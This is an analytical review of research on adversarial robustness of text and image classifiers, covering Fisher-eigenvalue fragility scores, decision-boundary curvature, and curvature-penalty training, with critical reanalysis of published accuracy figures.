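Datta and colleagues first tried the score on two clusters of artificial points in a plane. The points with the highest eigenvalues tended to lie near the boundary that a small network had learned, but a flat boundary would produce the same pattern. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) prove in *Dynamics to decision* that for two round clusters of equal size and spread, the output probability p of an ideal classifier is most sensitive exactly on the boundary, even though the boundary is straight. The gradient of the log-odds is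 the same everywhere in this case, so the peak comes entirely from the factor p(1 − p).

With three labels, the pattern can reverse. Panahi and colleagues show that sensitivity rises as an input moves straight away from parts of the boundary where the third label is almost as likely as the two tied ones (each tied label has a probability below about 0.38). In their model, the Fisher eigenvalue is a fixed multiple of this sensitivity, so it also has a local minimum on those parts of the boundary.

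### Equal eigenvalues at different distances

The eigenvalue uses the same two quantities as the first-order estimate of boundary distance, F/‖∇F‖, but combines them differently. The four made-up texts below all have an eigenvalue of 0.04. Their scores are linear, so the estimated distances are exact.

| Probability of predicted label | Margin F | Gradient length | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
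| 52% | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.67 | 3.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.01 | 2.29 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 20.0 | 0.46 |

The second text is more than 16 times as far from the boundary as the first. The fourth is close to the boundary, even though its label is nearly certain, because its score is so steep.

For a linear score, a high eigenvalue guarantees that the boundary is close, although the boundary can also be close when the eigenvalue is low. The distance times √λ equals F√(p(1 − p)), which never exceeds 0.66, so the distance is at most 0.66/√λ.

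The ranking also depends on how confident the classifier is overall. Suppose one text has a probability of 60 percent and a gradient of 1, and another has 90 percent and a gradient of 2. Their eigenvalues are 0.24 and 0.36, so the second looks more fragile. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change the labels, the distances or the boundary curvature, but the eigenvalues become about 1.7 and 0.0000001, so the first text now looks more fragile.

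### Tests on reviews and news stories

Datta and colleagues measured correlations for three types of classifier: a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), and FastText, a simple and very fast model. The datasets were Yelp reviews labeled positive or negative, AG News articles on four topics, and Chinese news articles from Sogou News on five topics.

In the first test, they took 1,000 Yelp reviews and repeatedly replaced 10 to 20 percent of the words in each with neighbors from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. The share of attempts that changed the classifier's label is a kind of flip rate, although each attempt changes many words at once. GloVe neighbors are words that appear in similar contexts, so they can be opposites, such as "good" and "bad", and some label changes may have been correct.

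In the second test, they moved the embeddings of 500 Yelp reviews along the leading eigenvector and searched for the smallest step that changed the label. The size of that step is a rough measure of the distance to the decision boundary, but it can overestimate that distance because the shortest path may lie in another direction. Neither test measures attack success.

| Dataset | Classifier | Correlation of λ with flip rate | Correlation of λ with smallest step |
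|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | CNN | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Yelp | FastText | 0.38 | −0.36 |
| Yelp | LSTM | 0.38 | −0.40 |
| AG News | CNN | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| AG News | FastText | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| AG News | LSTM | 0.26 | −0.27 |
| Sogou News | CNN | 0.22 | −0.26 |
| Sogou News | FastText | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Sogou News | LSTM | 0.31 | −0.21 |

All the correlations have the expected sign and are very unlikely to be due to chance. (The p-values for Yelp fit about 500 reviews in the first test and 1,000 in the second, the reverse of the stated sizes, but either number is large enough for this conclusion.) But the correlations are weak. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so the eigenvalue explains 4 to 14 percent of the variation in flip rate and 4 to 17 percent in the smallest step.

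The results look far more impressive when only extreme groups are compared. Datta and colleagues sorted the texts by eigenvalue and took between 200 and 1,200 from each end. On Yelp, word swaps succeeded about 85 percent of the time in the group with the highest eigenvalues and 10 percent in the group with the lowest. The figures were 50 and 5 percent on AG News, and 38 and 0 percent on Sogou News. Steps along the eigenvector separated the groups as well. On Yelp, a step of only 0.1 cut accuracy to between 40 and 50 percent in the high group and left it near 100 percent in the low group.

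The two sets of results are compatible, because comparing only the texts with the highest and lowest eigenvalues leaves out all those in the middle. If eigenvalues and flip rates both followed bell curves, with a correlation of 0.38, the top 1 percent of texts would have eigenvalues about 2.7 standard deviations above average. Their flip rates would average 0.38 × 2.7, or about one standard deviation, above the mean, and those of the bottom 1 percent would average about one standard deviation below it. If the standard deviation of the flip rate were 0.35, the groups would differby 0.7, close to the 0.75 on Yelp. But two more typical reviews, with eigenvalues one standard deviation above and below average, would differ by only 0.27 on average, and individual flip rates would vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 0.32. The eigenvalue could then be useful for collecting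 a batch of mostly fragile texts, but poor at predicting whether a particular review is fragile.

The relationship may also be stronger than the correlations suggest. The paper proposes the logarithm of the eigenvalue as its score but labels its correlations as using the eigenvalue itself. In its CNN examples, eigenvalues range from 0.0008 to 5.25. If the correlations use these raw values, a few very high ones could hide a steady relationship that a rank correlation would reveal.

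Closeness to the boundary alone doesn't explain the 85 percent on Yelp. If swaps were equally likely to push a review in either direction, even a review right next to the boundary would change its label only about half the time. Perhaps the swaps mostly weaken the words that support the current label. Or the figure may be one minus the accuracy after the swaps, which the paper plots and which fell below 20 percent in some cases. The 85 percent would then include reviews that the classifier had misjudged before the swaps, and such errors are probably more common near the boundary.

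The correlation tables omit BERT, so its correlations remain unknown. Datta and colleagues explain in the longer version that BERT's eigenvalues took too much computation, so they examined the model only through examples. They could have avoided this problem, because with two labels the formula above needs just one gradient per review, which is about as much work as one training step on that review.

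### Low scores and insensitivity to meaning

The examples include some convincing cases of fragility. The CNN's label for one film review, which had an eigenvalue of 5.25, changed from positive to negative when "favorite" was replaced with "preferred", or when Kirsten Dunst's name was replaced with Tom Cruise's, though neither edit should affect the label.

The examples for BERT are harder to interpret. In the "fragile" example, with an eigenvalue of 0.78, the label changed from positive to negative when "best" became "worst" in a sentence about the film's editing. This edit changed the meaning, and the classifier responded in the right direction. In the "robust" example, with an eigenvalue of 0.55, "excellent" became "terrible", "great" became "bad" and "loved" became "hated", yet the label stayed positive. Most readers would probably consider the second result worse. The two eigenvalues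 are much closer together than those of the CNN examples, although they come from opposite ends of the range.

A low eigenvalue means that small changes of any kind have little effect on the output, including changes that should matter, so a low score can reflect insensitivity to meaning as well as robustness. For example, a useless classifier that labels every text positive with the same probability has an eigenvalue of zero everywhere.

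A few edited reviews don't establish how common this is. In the CNN's most "robust" example, five words of criticism became praise and the prediction stayed negative, but the review still called the film a "turkey" and a "waste of celluloid", so negative may well have been the correct label. Human raters would have to relabel the edited reviews to determine which edits reversed the correct label. Each text could then have two reported flip rates, one for edits that preserve the correct label and one for edits that reverse it.

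High scores are similarly ambiguous. Datta and colleagues observe that their high-scoring reviews often mix praise and criticism, such as admiring the acting but not the editing. A good classifier should have low confidence on such a review, and a small edit could reasonably determine whether it is positive or negative. The longer version calls these texts "difficult" instead of "fragile", and "difficult" is perhaps the better word for many of them.

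The longer version also compares eigenvalues before and after people made small edits intended to reverse a text's correct label. The average change was close to zero for both BERT and the CNN. The paper concludes that such edits are not difficult for the models and so are of little use for testing robustness. That doesn't follow, because a model could be equally steep and confident before and after the edit and still mislabel the edited text.

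### Comparison with plain confidence

Neither version compares the eigenvalue with the classifier's own confidence, which requires no gradient computation. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because confidence may account for most of the ranking. When p rises from 90 to 99.99 percent, p(1 − p) shrinks by a factor of 900, and the gradient would have to be 30 times as long to keep the eigenvalue the same. Unless gradient lengths vary greatly between texts, sorting by eigenvalue is almost the same as sorting by confidence.

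The obvious test would be to correlate the flip rate with p, F/‖∇F‖ and λ on the same texts, then check whether λ still helps predict flips among texts with similar confidence. F/‖∇F‖ would be hard to improve on as a predictor of the smallest step that flips the label. It uses the same information as λ, and with two labels and a linear score it would predict that step exactly.

Research on images has not filled the gap. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that λ is approximately e^(−F)‖∇F‖² for confident predictions, which makes its dependence on the margin explicit. They average λ over many images to compare whole models, and check the result against attacks and two gradient-based measures, but not against confidence. Among their four CIFAR-10 models, the one with the lowest average was the hardest to attack. However, a standard attack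 succeeded more often against a vision transformer than against a ResNet (97 percent of the time versus 89 percent), even though the transformer had a lower average (0.61 versus 0.77). They also say the score includes "second-order curvature", which their own formula contradicts.

### Later uses on text

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the experiments of Datta and colleagues or added the missing comparison. In related work, *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) uses the leading eigenvectors of the same matrix to identify the parts of a medical image to which a classifier is most sensitive.

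Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, add up all the matrix's eigenvalues to estimate how much a language model's answer to a question changes when other text precedes the question. With two possible answers, this sum is the Fisher eigenvalue. Across 14 models, they compared this estimate with a direct one from 128 or 256 sample contexts per question. Rank correlations were 0.37 to 0.78 for open questions but only 0.18 to 0.47 for yes-or-no questions, which are the closest to classification. The result again concerns changes in probabilities, which need not change the answer. Similarly, Wei and colleagues note that an attack on an image classifier can raise the loss without changing the predicted label.

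The closest thing to a new test on word swaps is in *Prompt Geometry*, by Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026). They wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 variants of each by replacing one token with a similar one. They measured how much each swap changed the probabilities of the first token in the reply. Their prediction for a swap δ was √(δᵀGδ), with G computed at the original message. This uses the swap's actual direction, whereas the eigenvalue describes only the worst direction.

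| Prediction | GPT-2 | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Fisher matrix at the original message | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Fisher matrix along the whole path to the edited message | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The figures are average rank correlations with the actual change. On Qwen3, the newer of the two models, the Fisher matrix at the original message predicted the change hardly better than plain distance did, apparently because a one-token swap is too large for a local approximation. The output was typically about four times as sensitive halfway to the new token as at the ends in GPT-2, and 1.6 times as sensitive in Qwen3.

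This casts doubt on Datta and colleagues' explanation for their correlations, that swapping a few words in a long text resembles a tiny step in embedding space. It doesn't contradict the correlations. Cavanagh and colleagues rank the possible edits to one message rather than ranking different messages by fragility. The classifier's confidence on a text could also predict that text's flip rate even if the local matrix is little help in predicting the effect of any particular swap.

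In one message to Qwen3, replacing "you" with "Vous" made the model reply in French, the largest change among the 50 variants. The matrix at the original message ranked this swap 26th, while the calculation along the path ranked it second. But the path calculation requires evaluating the model at the edited message and at several points between the two messages, and a single run on the edited message gives the exact change.

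## Whether more robust models have flatter boundaries

The Fisher eigenvalue leaves out the boundary's shape, so it can't show whether robust classifiers have flatter boundaries than fragile ones. A few studies have measured boundaries directly, but only for image classifiers. The same geometry applies to text, but the typical sizes and signs of the curvatures may differ. These studies used convolutional networks, while most modern text classifiers are transformers. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) found that images were farther from the boundary along the gradient in transformers than in convolutional networks.

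### Curved directions and vulnerable directions

In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues examined two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny color photographs in ten categories. At the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. To test whether different images share the curved directions, they used 100 training images to find the 200 directions, out of 3,072, in which the boundary tended to curve most. The boundary also curved strongly in the leading directions near images they hadn't used. Noise confined to the 200 directions changed many more predicted labels than equally large noise in the other 2,872.

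Adversarial changes favored the same directions. The part of an adversarial change that lay within the 200 directions was 0.64 times as long as the whole change in one network and 0.60 times as long in the other. For random noise, the ratio was 0.25, as expected by chance.

This overlap suggests another explanation for the vulnerability. The smallest adversarial change is perpendicular to the boundary, so if much of it lies within the 200 directions, noise in those directions also points more directly at the boundary. At 0.64, even a perfectly flat boundary would be about three times closer for typical noise inside the subspace than for noise outside it. Fawzi and colleagues don't separate this effect from bending. They also measure the shared bending by its absolute value, so it's unclear whether the boundary bends toward the images in these directions or away from them.

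Jetley and colleagues found that, in several image networks, moving images of all kinds along the most positively curved direction pushed them into one particular class. For example, adding faint diamond stripes to an image of a deer made a network classify it as a frog. They argue that the network relies on these directions to tell the classes apart, so suppressing its response to them would also reduce accuracy. If they are right, flattening a boundary may make a classifier less accurate. But they measured curvature as the unprojected second derivative of the score, which is only indirect evidence about the boundary.

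### What adversarial training does

Paiton and colleagues made the most careful comparison, using two copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, with smooth activation functions. One copy was trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, and the other was trained adversarially, with image changes of length up to 0.5. They measured curvature at ten boundary points for each of 50 images that both copies classified correctly.

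Adversarial training flattened the boundary, both close to the images and halfway between ordinary images. The difference was larger in the directions in which the boundary is closest than in random directions. Results were similar for a bigger network, tested on ten images, and mostly similar for networks trained on handwritten digits. The training method affected the boundary's flatness much more than the architecture did, although both CIFAR-10 architectures were variants of ResNet.

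The boundary was also much farther from the test images in the adversarially trained network. Only 12 of 100 images were within 0.25 of it, compared with 98 in the ordinary network. The median distance rose from a little over 0.1 to about 0.8.

Positive curvature can't exceed one over the distance from the image to the boundary, so some flattening has to occur when the boundary moves farther away. For the median image, this limit fell from almost 10 to about 1.2. The greater distance can't explain any flattening of negative curvature, which has no limit.

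Curvature can also fall while the boundary keeps its shape. If training enlarged the boundary eightfold around an image, every curvature would be divided by eight, but curvature times the image's distance to the boundary would stay the same. Paiton and colleagues compare the curvatures themselves, so their results don't show how far this product fell.

### When the boundary bends away

The mean curvature that Paiton and colleagues and Fawzi and colleagues report near images in ordinary networks tends to be negative, so on average the boundary bends away from the image. If robust models were robust because their boundaries no longer wrap tightly around the inputs, the curvature in ordinary models should instead be strongly positive.

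*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) interprets a bias toward negative curvature as a sign that the regions are highly nonconvex. A region is nonconvex if a straight line between two of its points can leave it. One negative principal curvature is enough to make a region nonconvex, so negative curvature alone doesn't show how strongly nonconvex the region is. In ImageNet networks, Fawzi and colleagues found that a random blend of two images with the same label kept that label about 80 percent of the time, but a blend of five or more usually lost it.

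Negative mean curvature protects against random noise. Suppose an image with 3,072 coordinates is 0.1 from the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a typical random path heading toward it reaches it after about 5.5 units. With a mean curvature of −0.001, the path needs 6.8 units, and with −0.002 it never reaches the boundary, provided the local shape continues that far. Flattening this boundary without moving it would therefore make random noise more effective. Adversarial training probably more than offsets this by increasing the distance to the boundary.

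A boundary with negative mean curvature can still have strong positive curvature in a few directions, such as the shared ones that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used to build universal perturbations. An attacker can choose those directions, so flattening the boundary along them could help, but showing this would require reporting the positive curvatures separately instead of averaging them with the negative ones.

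### Fitting a circle from labels alone

Sun compared many more models with a method that needs only a classifier's labels, not its scores or gradients. It starts with two images that have different labels and follows an existing attack, which moves along the boundary toward the first image. Each round of the attack yields one estimate of curvature:

1. Take the current boundary point and call its distance from the image 1.
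2. Add random noise to this point many times and note which labels result. This gives a rough estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
3. In the plane that contains this direction, the image and the boundary point, search along a semicircle for a second boundary point.
4. Consider the circles through both points that bulge toward the image. Each has one point closest to the image, and together these closest points form a curve.
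5. Search along that curve until the label changes. The circle whose closest point is there is the estimate of the boundary, and one over its radius is the curvature.

For example, if the two boundary points are 30 degrees apart as seen from the image, and the search in step 5 ends at 15 degrees, the radius is 0.26 and the curvature is 3.9.

The estimate has no sign, but the circles in step 4 all correspond to negative curvature in the convention used here. If the boundary wraps around the image instead, the search ends at the second boundary point and the result is close to zero. A model's boundary can therefore look flat either because it is flat or because it often wraps around the images.

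Sun applied the method to seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, three adversarially trained ImageNet models and a standard model for each dataset, using 100 pairs of images. The table shows the mean logarithm of the estimated curvature for the ImageNet models, all ResNet-50s, at three ranges of distance from the image.

| ImageNet model | Accuracy under attack | Distance 30–40 | Distance 50–60 | Distance 70–80 |
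|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 3.24 | 3.39 | 3.44 |
| Adversarially trained A | 26.2% | 0.59 | 1.93 | 2.14 |
| Adversarially trained B | 29.2% | 0.80 | 1.79 | 2.36 |
| Adversarially trained C | 35.0% | 0.17 | 1.45 | 2.10 |

These must be natural logarithms, because Sun discarded all curvatures above 1,000, so base-10 logarithms could not exceed 3. Converted back, typical curvatures are about 26 to 31 for the standard model and about 1.2 to 11 for the adversarially trained ones.

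Robust models have much flatter boundaries than standard ones, but among robust models, greater robustness doesn't always mean a flatter boundary. Model B is more robust than model A, yet its boundary is more curved in four of the five distance ranges that Sun used. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model has a more curved boundary than the second most robust in all five ranges. Three ImageNet models trained to withstand ordinary corruptions such as blur are only slightly flatter than the standard model, at 2.7 to 3.3, so at least that kind of robustness doesn't require a flat boundary.

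### Units, omissions and distances

Each round sets the current distance to 1, so the estimates are curvature times distance. This is a sensible unit and allows fair comparisons within a column of the table, but comparisons along a row can mislead. For example, the standard model's values rise slightly with distance, even though its curvature in ordinary units falls by about 40 percent between the first and last columns.

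Sun dropped the curvatures above 1,000 as bad estimates, which seems justified. A circle through two points can't be narrower than the gap between them, so a curvature that high requires the two boundary points to be less than 0.2 percent of the image's distance apart. The remaining values have a weakness for the same reason. A curvature of 26 requires a gap of less than 8 percent, so the estimate depends on how far the attack moves in each round, which may differ between models.

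The choice of distances matters more. The main CIFAR-10 comparison starts at a distance of 1, which is about ten times the median distance to the nearest boundary in Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network, but only slightly beyond the median in their adversarially trained one. In a separate test at distances below 1, Sun reports a value of −1.66 for the standard CIFAR-10 model. Four of the seven robust models have similar values, between −1.64 and −1.90, at distances of 1 to 2. Much of the difference on CIFAR-10 therefore disappears when one compares each model fairly close to its nearest boundary, although the other three robust models are still flatter, at −3.0 to −3.3. The gap remains on ImageNet, where the standard model has a value of 2.23 even at distances below 10.

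For the standard CIFAR-10 model at distances of 1 to 2, the main comparison gives −0.63, but a check of the method's settings gives 1.49 to 1.79. This difference is unexplained, and it is larger than the gap between the standard model and some of the robust ones. The check also shows that the estimate falls when step 2 uses more noise samples. This would be expected if the plane often cuts the boundary at a slant, because a slanted cut produces a tighter curve than a perpendicular one.

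Despite these problems, Sun and Paiton and colleagues used very different methods and agree on the main point that adversarially trained image models tend to have flatter boundaries.

### From models to single inputs

A correlation between curvature and flip rate across models may not hold among the inputs of any one model. In a made-up example, three inputs have boundary curvatures of 2, 4 and 6 in an ordinary model and flip rates of 60, 50 and 40 percent. After adversarial training, the curvatures are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the flip rates are 12, 10 and 8 percent. The robust model is flatter, and curvature and flip rate have a correlation of 0.65 across all six cases. But within each model, the input with the most curvature flips least often, so using high curvature to find the fragile inputs would pick the wrong ones.

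Even the claim about models is hard to establish as causal, because training can change distance, steepness and curvature together. Comparing images at the same distance from the boundary in two models would help, but the two ResNet-50s of Paiton and colleagues allow few such comparisons. Almost every image is within 0.25 of the boundary in one network, and only about one in eight is in the other. Matching images by distance is much easier within a single network.

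Sun also makes a comparison within single models, but between two kinds of boundary rather than two groups of images. The figures in the table come from targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen label and so trace the edge of that label's region. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. In the standard ImageNet model, the untargeted boundary is far flatter, with a value of −0.89 at distances of 30 to 40, compared with 3.24 for the targeted boundary. Yet untargeted attacks make faster progress, so Sun concludes that curvature can't simply be read as a measure of how well attacks succeed. The obvious explanation for the faster progress is that the nearest wrong label is usually closer than one chosen in advance.

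Paiton and colleagues have most of the measurements needed to compare images at similar distances from the boundary within one network, but they report only differences between training methods. Research on text still lacks the first step, linking boundary distance to resistance to rewording, which Datta and colleagues left for future work.

### Boundaries of language models

Three studies have looked at the decision boundaries of language models, but none of them computes curvature.

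Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, treated the next token as the label. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The capital of France is" and shifted its embedding until two tokens almost tied. Then they moved the embedding across a plane in steps of 10⁻¹⁰ and recorded which token ranked first. About 16 percent of neighboring grid points had different top tokens, and the plane contained roughly 800 regions. Rounding error, rather than extreme curvature, caused this fragmentation. At a step of 0.1, the model's sensitivity in different directions followed the order that its derivatives predict. The computed boundary is therefore smooth only above a certain scale.

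Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found ragged boundaries in much larger models. They gave each model a prompt listing points in a plane, with their coordinates and labels, and asked it to label new points. Models from Llama to GPT-4o produced fragmented regions even when a straight line separated the two classes. Adding examples raised accuracy, but the regions stayed fragmented, and larger models weren't clearly smoother. Training on 1,000 similar tasks produced smoother boundaries. The points were numbers written as text, not embeddings, and the researchers judged smoothness by eye. They also found ragged regions in ordinary text classification, but they first projected the texts into two dimensions, which can itself make a smooth boundary look broken.

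Only Liang and colleagues compare models that should differ in robustness. They describe the boundary as smoother and flatter after safety training, based on plots for harmful requests that showed broad areas where the gap between the two most likely answers was small. But by their own definition, a small gap means that the request is close to a boundary. Taken literally, the plots would show that safety training moved the requests closer to a boundary, not that it flattened the boundary. The two most likely answers are probably often both refusals in different words, in which case it makes no difference to safety which one the model gives. To test whether safety training flattens the boundary between refusing and complying, one would have to define F as the gap between those two options and measure how the surface F = 0 bends.

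## Whether training for lower curvature makes text classifiers more robust

If curvature makes a classifier fragile, training that lowers curvature should make it more robust. Such training tests the idea more directly than measuring boundaries after adversarial training, which also moves the boundaries away from the data. But the result is hard to interpret if the training also makes the classifier's scores less steep.

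The idea comes from research on images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned networks with a penalty on how much the loss gradient changes over a short step h in a direction z, which they took from the signs of the gradient:

$$\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\|^2$$

On CIFAR-10, training for lower curvature raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0 to 36.3 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.9 to 81.2 percent. The researchers concluded that reduced curvature is a cause of adversarial training's success rather than a by-product.

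A later test weakens that conclusion. When Srinivas and colleagues applied the same curvature penalty on CIFAR-100, it shrank the loss gradient exactly as much as their gradient penalty did. The two models were about equally accurate under attack (61.3 and 61.1 percent for a step of 0.1), although the one trained with the curvature penalty had higher normalized curvature. Another model, with smoother activation functions, had a normalized curvature of only 70 but a gradient of 18.1, and its accuracy under attack was 38.0 percent, barely above the standard model's. The curvature penalty therefore probably worked mostly by making the loss less steep.

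Other researchers have tried to reduce curvature indirectly. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that smoother activation functions largely prevent adversarially trained networks from losing robustness on new images late in training. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives a limit on a network's curvature from its layers and uses that limit as a penalty. One reason for using indirect methods is that explicit curvature penalties can slow training, by a factor of about four in the experiments of *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026).

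### Limits on first and second derivatives

For text, Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, started with first derivatives. Let g be one output of a network layer. Their Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) contains a number Mⱼ for each input coordinate, and the size of ∂g/∂xⱼ never exceeds Mⱼ for any input. In June 2026, Bouri and colleagues added the Smooth Growth Bound Tensor (S-GBT), whose entries Tⱼₖ limit the second derivatives ∂²g/∂xⱼ∂xₖ in the same way. Together, the two sets of numbers limit how far a change δ can move the output:

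$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)| \le \sum_j M_j|\delta_j| + \tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

The entries of T that link coordinates of two different words limit how strongly two swaps can interact.

Training minimizes the usual classification loss plus both sets of limits, summed over all the layer's outputs i:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \beta\sum_{i,j}M_{ij} + \gamma\sum_{i,j,k}T_{ijk}$$

The constants β and γ set the strength of the two penalties.

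As an example of the inequality with two coordinates, let g = tanh(x₁ + 0.5x₂). The slope of tanh is at most 1, so M is (1, 0.5). The second derivative of tanh is at most 0.77 in size, so T₁₁ is 0.77, T₁₂ and T₂₁ are 0.385, and T₂₂ is about 0.19. Suppose the input moves from (1, 0.4) to (0.6, 0), a change of −0.4 in each coordinate. The linear term is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.60 and the quadratic term is 0.14, so g can change by at most 0.74 according to the inequality. It actually falls from 0.83 to 0.54, a change of about 0.30.

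The linear term alone limits the change to 0.60, because the slope never exceeds M anywhere along the path. Adding the quadratic term can only loosen this limit, so S-GBT doesn't give a tighter guarantee than GBM for the same network, although Bouri and colleagues say it does. Second derivatives would help if the linear term used the actual gradient at the starting point instead of M. The slope of tanh there is 0.305, which gives a linear term of 0.18 and a total of 0.32, close to the true change.

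### The limit for a convolutional network

The convolutional network (CNN) in these experiments slides filters across the text, each covering three, four or five words at a time. It applies tanh to each filter's responses and keeps only the largest value, a step called max-pooling. A final layer turns the filters' largest values into label scores.

For filter i, let mᵢⱼ be the size of the largest weight that it can apply to coordinate j as it slides. Apart from a small difference in how the two papers write the range of positions, the limits are then

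$$M_{ij}=m_{ij}, \qquad T_{ijk}=0.77\,m_{ij}\,m_{ik}$$

The second formula holds because differentiating tanh(w·x + b) twice brings out two weights. Every limit on curvature is thus a product of two limits on steepness. With Rᵢ for the sum of mᵢⱼ over all coordinates, the two penalties become

$$\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}=\sum_i R_i, \qquad \sum_{i,j,k}T_{ijk}=0.77\sum_i R_i^2$$

The curvature penalty adds no information to the steepness penalty and only puts more pressure on the filters with the largest weights. Two filters with sums of 3 and 1 have a steepness penalty of 4 and a curvature penalty of 7.7. If both sums are 2, the steepness penalty is still 4, but the curvature penalty falls to 6.2. To lower the curvature penalty, training must lower the steepness limit of at least one filter.

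Max-pooling causes a separate problem because the proof assumes that each filter's largest response stays at the same place in the text, and a word swap can move it. Tiny changes to a word outside that place don't affect the filter's output, so all the output's derivatives with respect to that word are zero. But replacing the word may produce a new largest response. The published inequality still holds because its linear term covers all positions, but the tighter version with the actual gradient would fail.

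### The published results

Bouri and colleagues trained a CNN and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions. They used IMDB reviews and Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions and answers on ten topics. They then used three attacks to try to change the labels the models gave to 1,000 test texts. PWWS replaces one word after another with synonyms from WordNet. GA (a genetic algorithm) and PSO (particle swarm optimization) search over combinations of replacements.

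Without any defense, the classifiers' accuracy under these attacks was at most 2.6 percent on IMDB and 12.2 percent on Yahoo. With S-GBT, it was 80 to 92 percent. The largest reported gain over GBM was 23.4 points, for the CNN on Yahoo under PSO (90.7 versus 67.3 percent).

These figures cover only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. S-GBT also misclassified more unaltered texts than GBM did. For the CNN, accuracy on these texts was 79.4 percent with S-GBT and 90.2 with GBM on IMDB, and 63.3 and 72.8 on Yahoo. For the BiLSTM, it was 88.4 and 89.6 on IMDB, and 66.4 and 73.0 on Yahoo.

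Leaving out the texts that a model misclassifies before any attack can make a poor classifier look robust. A program that labels every review positive is right on half of IMDB, and no attack can change its answers, so its accuracy under attack is 100 percent by this measure. Multiplying that figure by the accuracy on unaltered texts gives the share of all texts that the model classifies correctly even under attack, which is 50 percent for this program.

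| Classifier and attack | S-GBT as published | S-GBT × accuracy on unaltered texts | GBM as published | GBM × accuracy on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN, PWWS | 80.3% | 63.8% | 76.3% | 68.8% |
| IMDB, CNN, GA | 83.0% | 65.9% | 76.6% | 69.1% |
| IMDB, CNN, PSO | 92.3% | 73.3% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM, PWWS | 86.1% | 76.1% | 76.8% | 68.8% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM, GA | 85.6% | 75.7% | 77.8% | 69.7% |
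| IMDB, BiLSTM, PSO | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% | 75.5% |
| Yahoo, CNN, PWWS | 88.6% | 56.1% | 66.2% | 48.2% |
| Yahoo, CNN, GA | 89.0% | 56.3% | 66.1% | 48.1% |
| Yahoo, CNN, PSO | 90.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% | 49.0% |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM, PWWS | 88.0% | 58.4% | 67.0% | 48.9% |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM, GA | 87.5% | 58.1% | 67.0% | 48.9% |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM, PSO | 89.8% | 59.6% | 68.6% | 50.1% |

If the GBM figures also left out initial mistakes, the last column would be the right comparison. S-GBT would then be ahead in nine of the twelve cases and behind for the CNN on IMDB.

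### What the baseline figures count

The GBM figures almost certainly cover all texts, including those the model misclassified before any attack. Bouri and Saoud attacked 1,000 randomly sampled texts and don't mention excluding any that the model misclassified. They copied most of their baselines from *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022), which sampled texts the same way. The S-GBT paper repeated the GBM paper's figures unchanged.

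The reported figures support the same conclusion. An attack can only turn right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy over all texts can't be higher under attack than without it, apart from sampling error. Ten of the twelve S-GBT figures are higher under attack, but none of the GBM or baseline figures are. In Yang and colleagues' paper, one baseline, an LSTM, classified only 42.6 percent of unaltered Yelp reviews correctly and had an accuracy of 42.1 percent under PWWS. If the second figure covered only correctly classified reviews, the attack would have flipped more than half of them, and the closeness of the two figures would be a coincidence.

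S-GBT's second column should therefore be compared with GBM's published figures, and S-GBT is behind in all twelve cases. The gaps for the BiLSTM on IMDB are 0.7 to 2.6 points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 texts. The other nine gaps are between 8 and 13 points.

Lower accuracy on unaltered texts doesn't explain all of this. Dividing GBM's figures by its accuracy on unaltered texts gives the share of its correct answers that stayed correct under attack. For the CNN on IMDB under PWWS, this share is 84.6 percent, against 80.3 for S-GBT. GBM is ahead on this measure too in eleven of the twelve cases, and trails by 0.4 points in the other.

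(The published S-GBT figures also contain inconsistencies. The paper lists its gain over GBM for the CNN on IMDB under PWWS as 5.7 points, but its accuracies differ by 4.0. A search for the best β and γ gives the BiLSTM at most 82.0 percent under PWWS, while the main table has 86.1. Correcting the CNN's accuracy upward to match the stated gain would still leave it behind GBM.)

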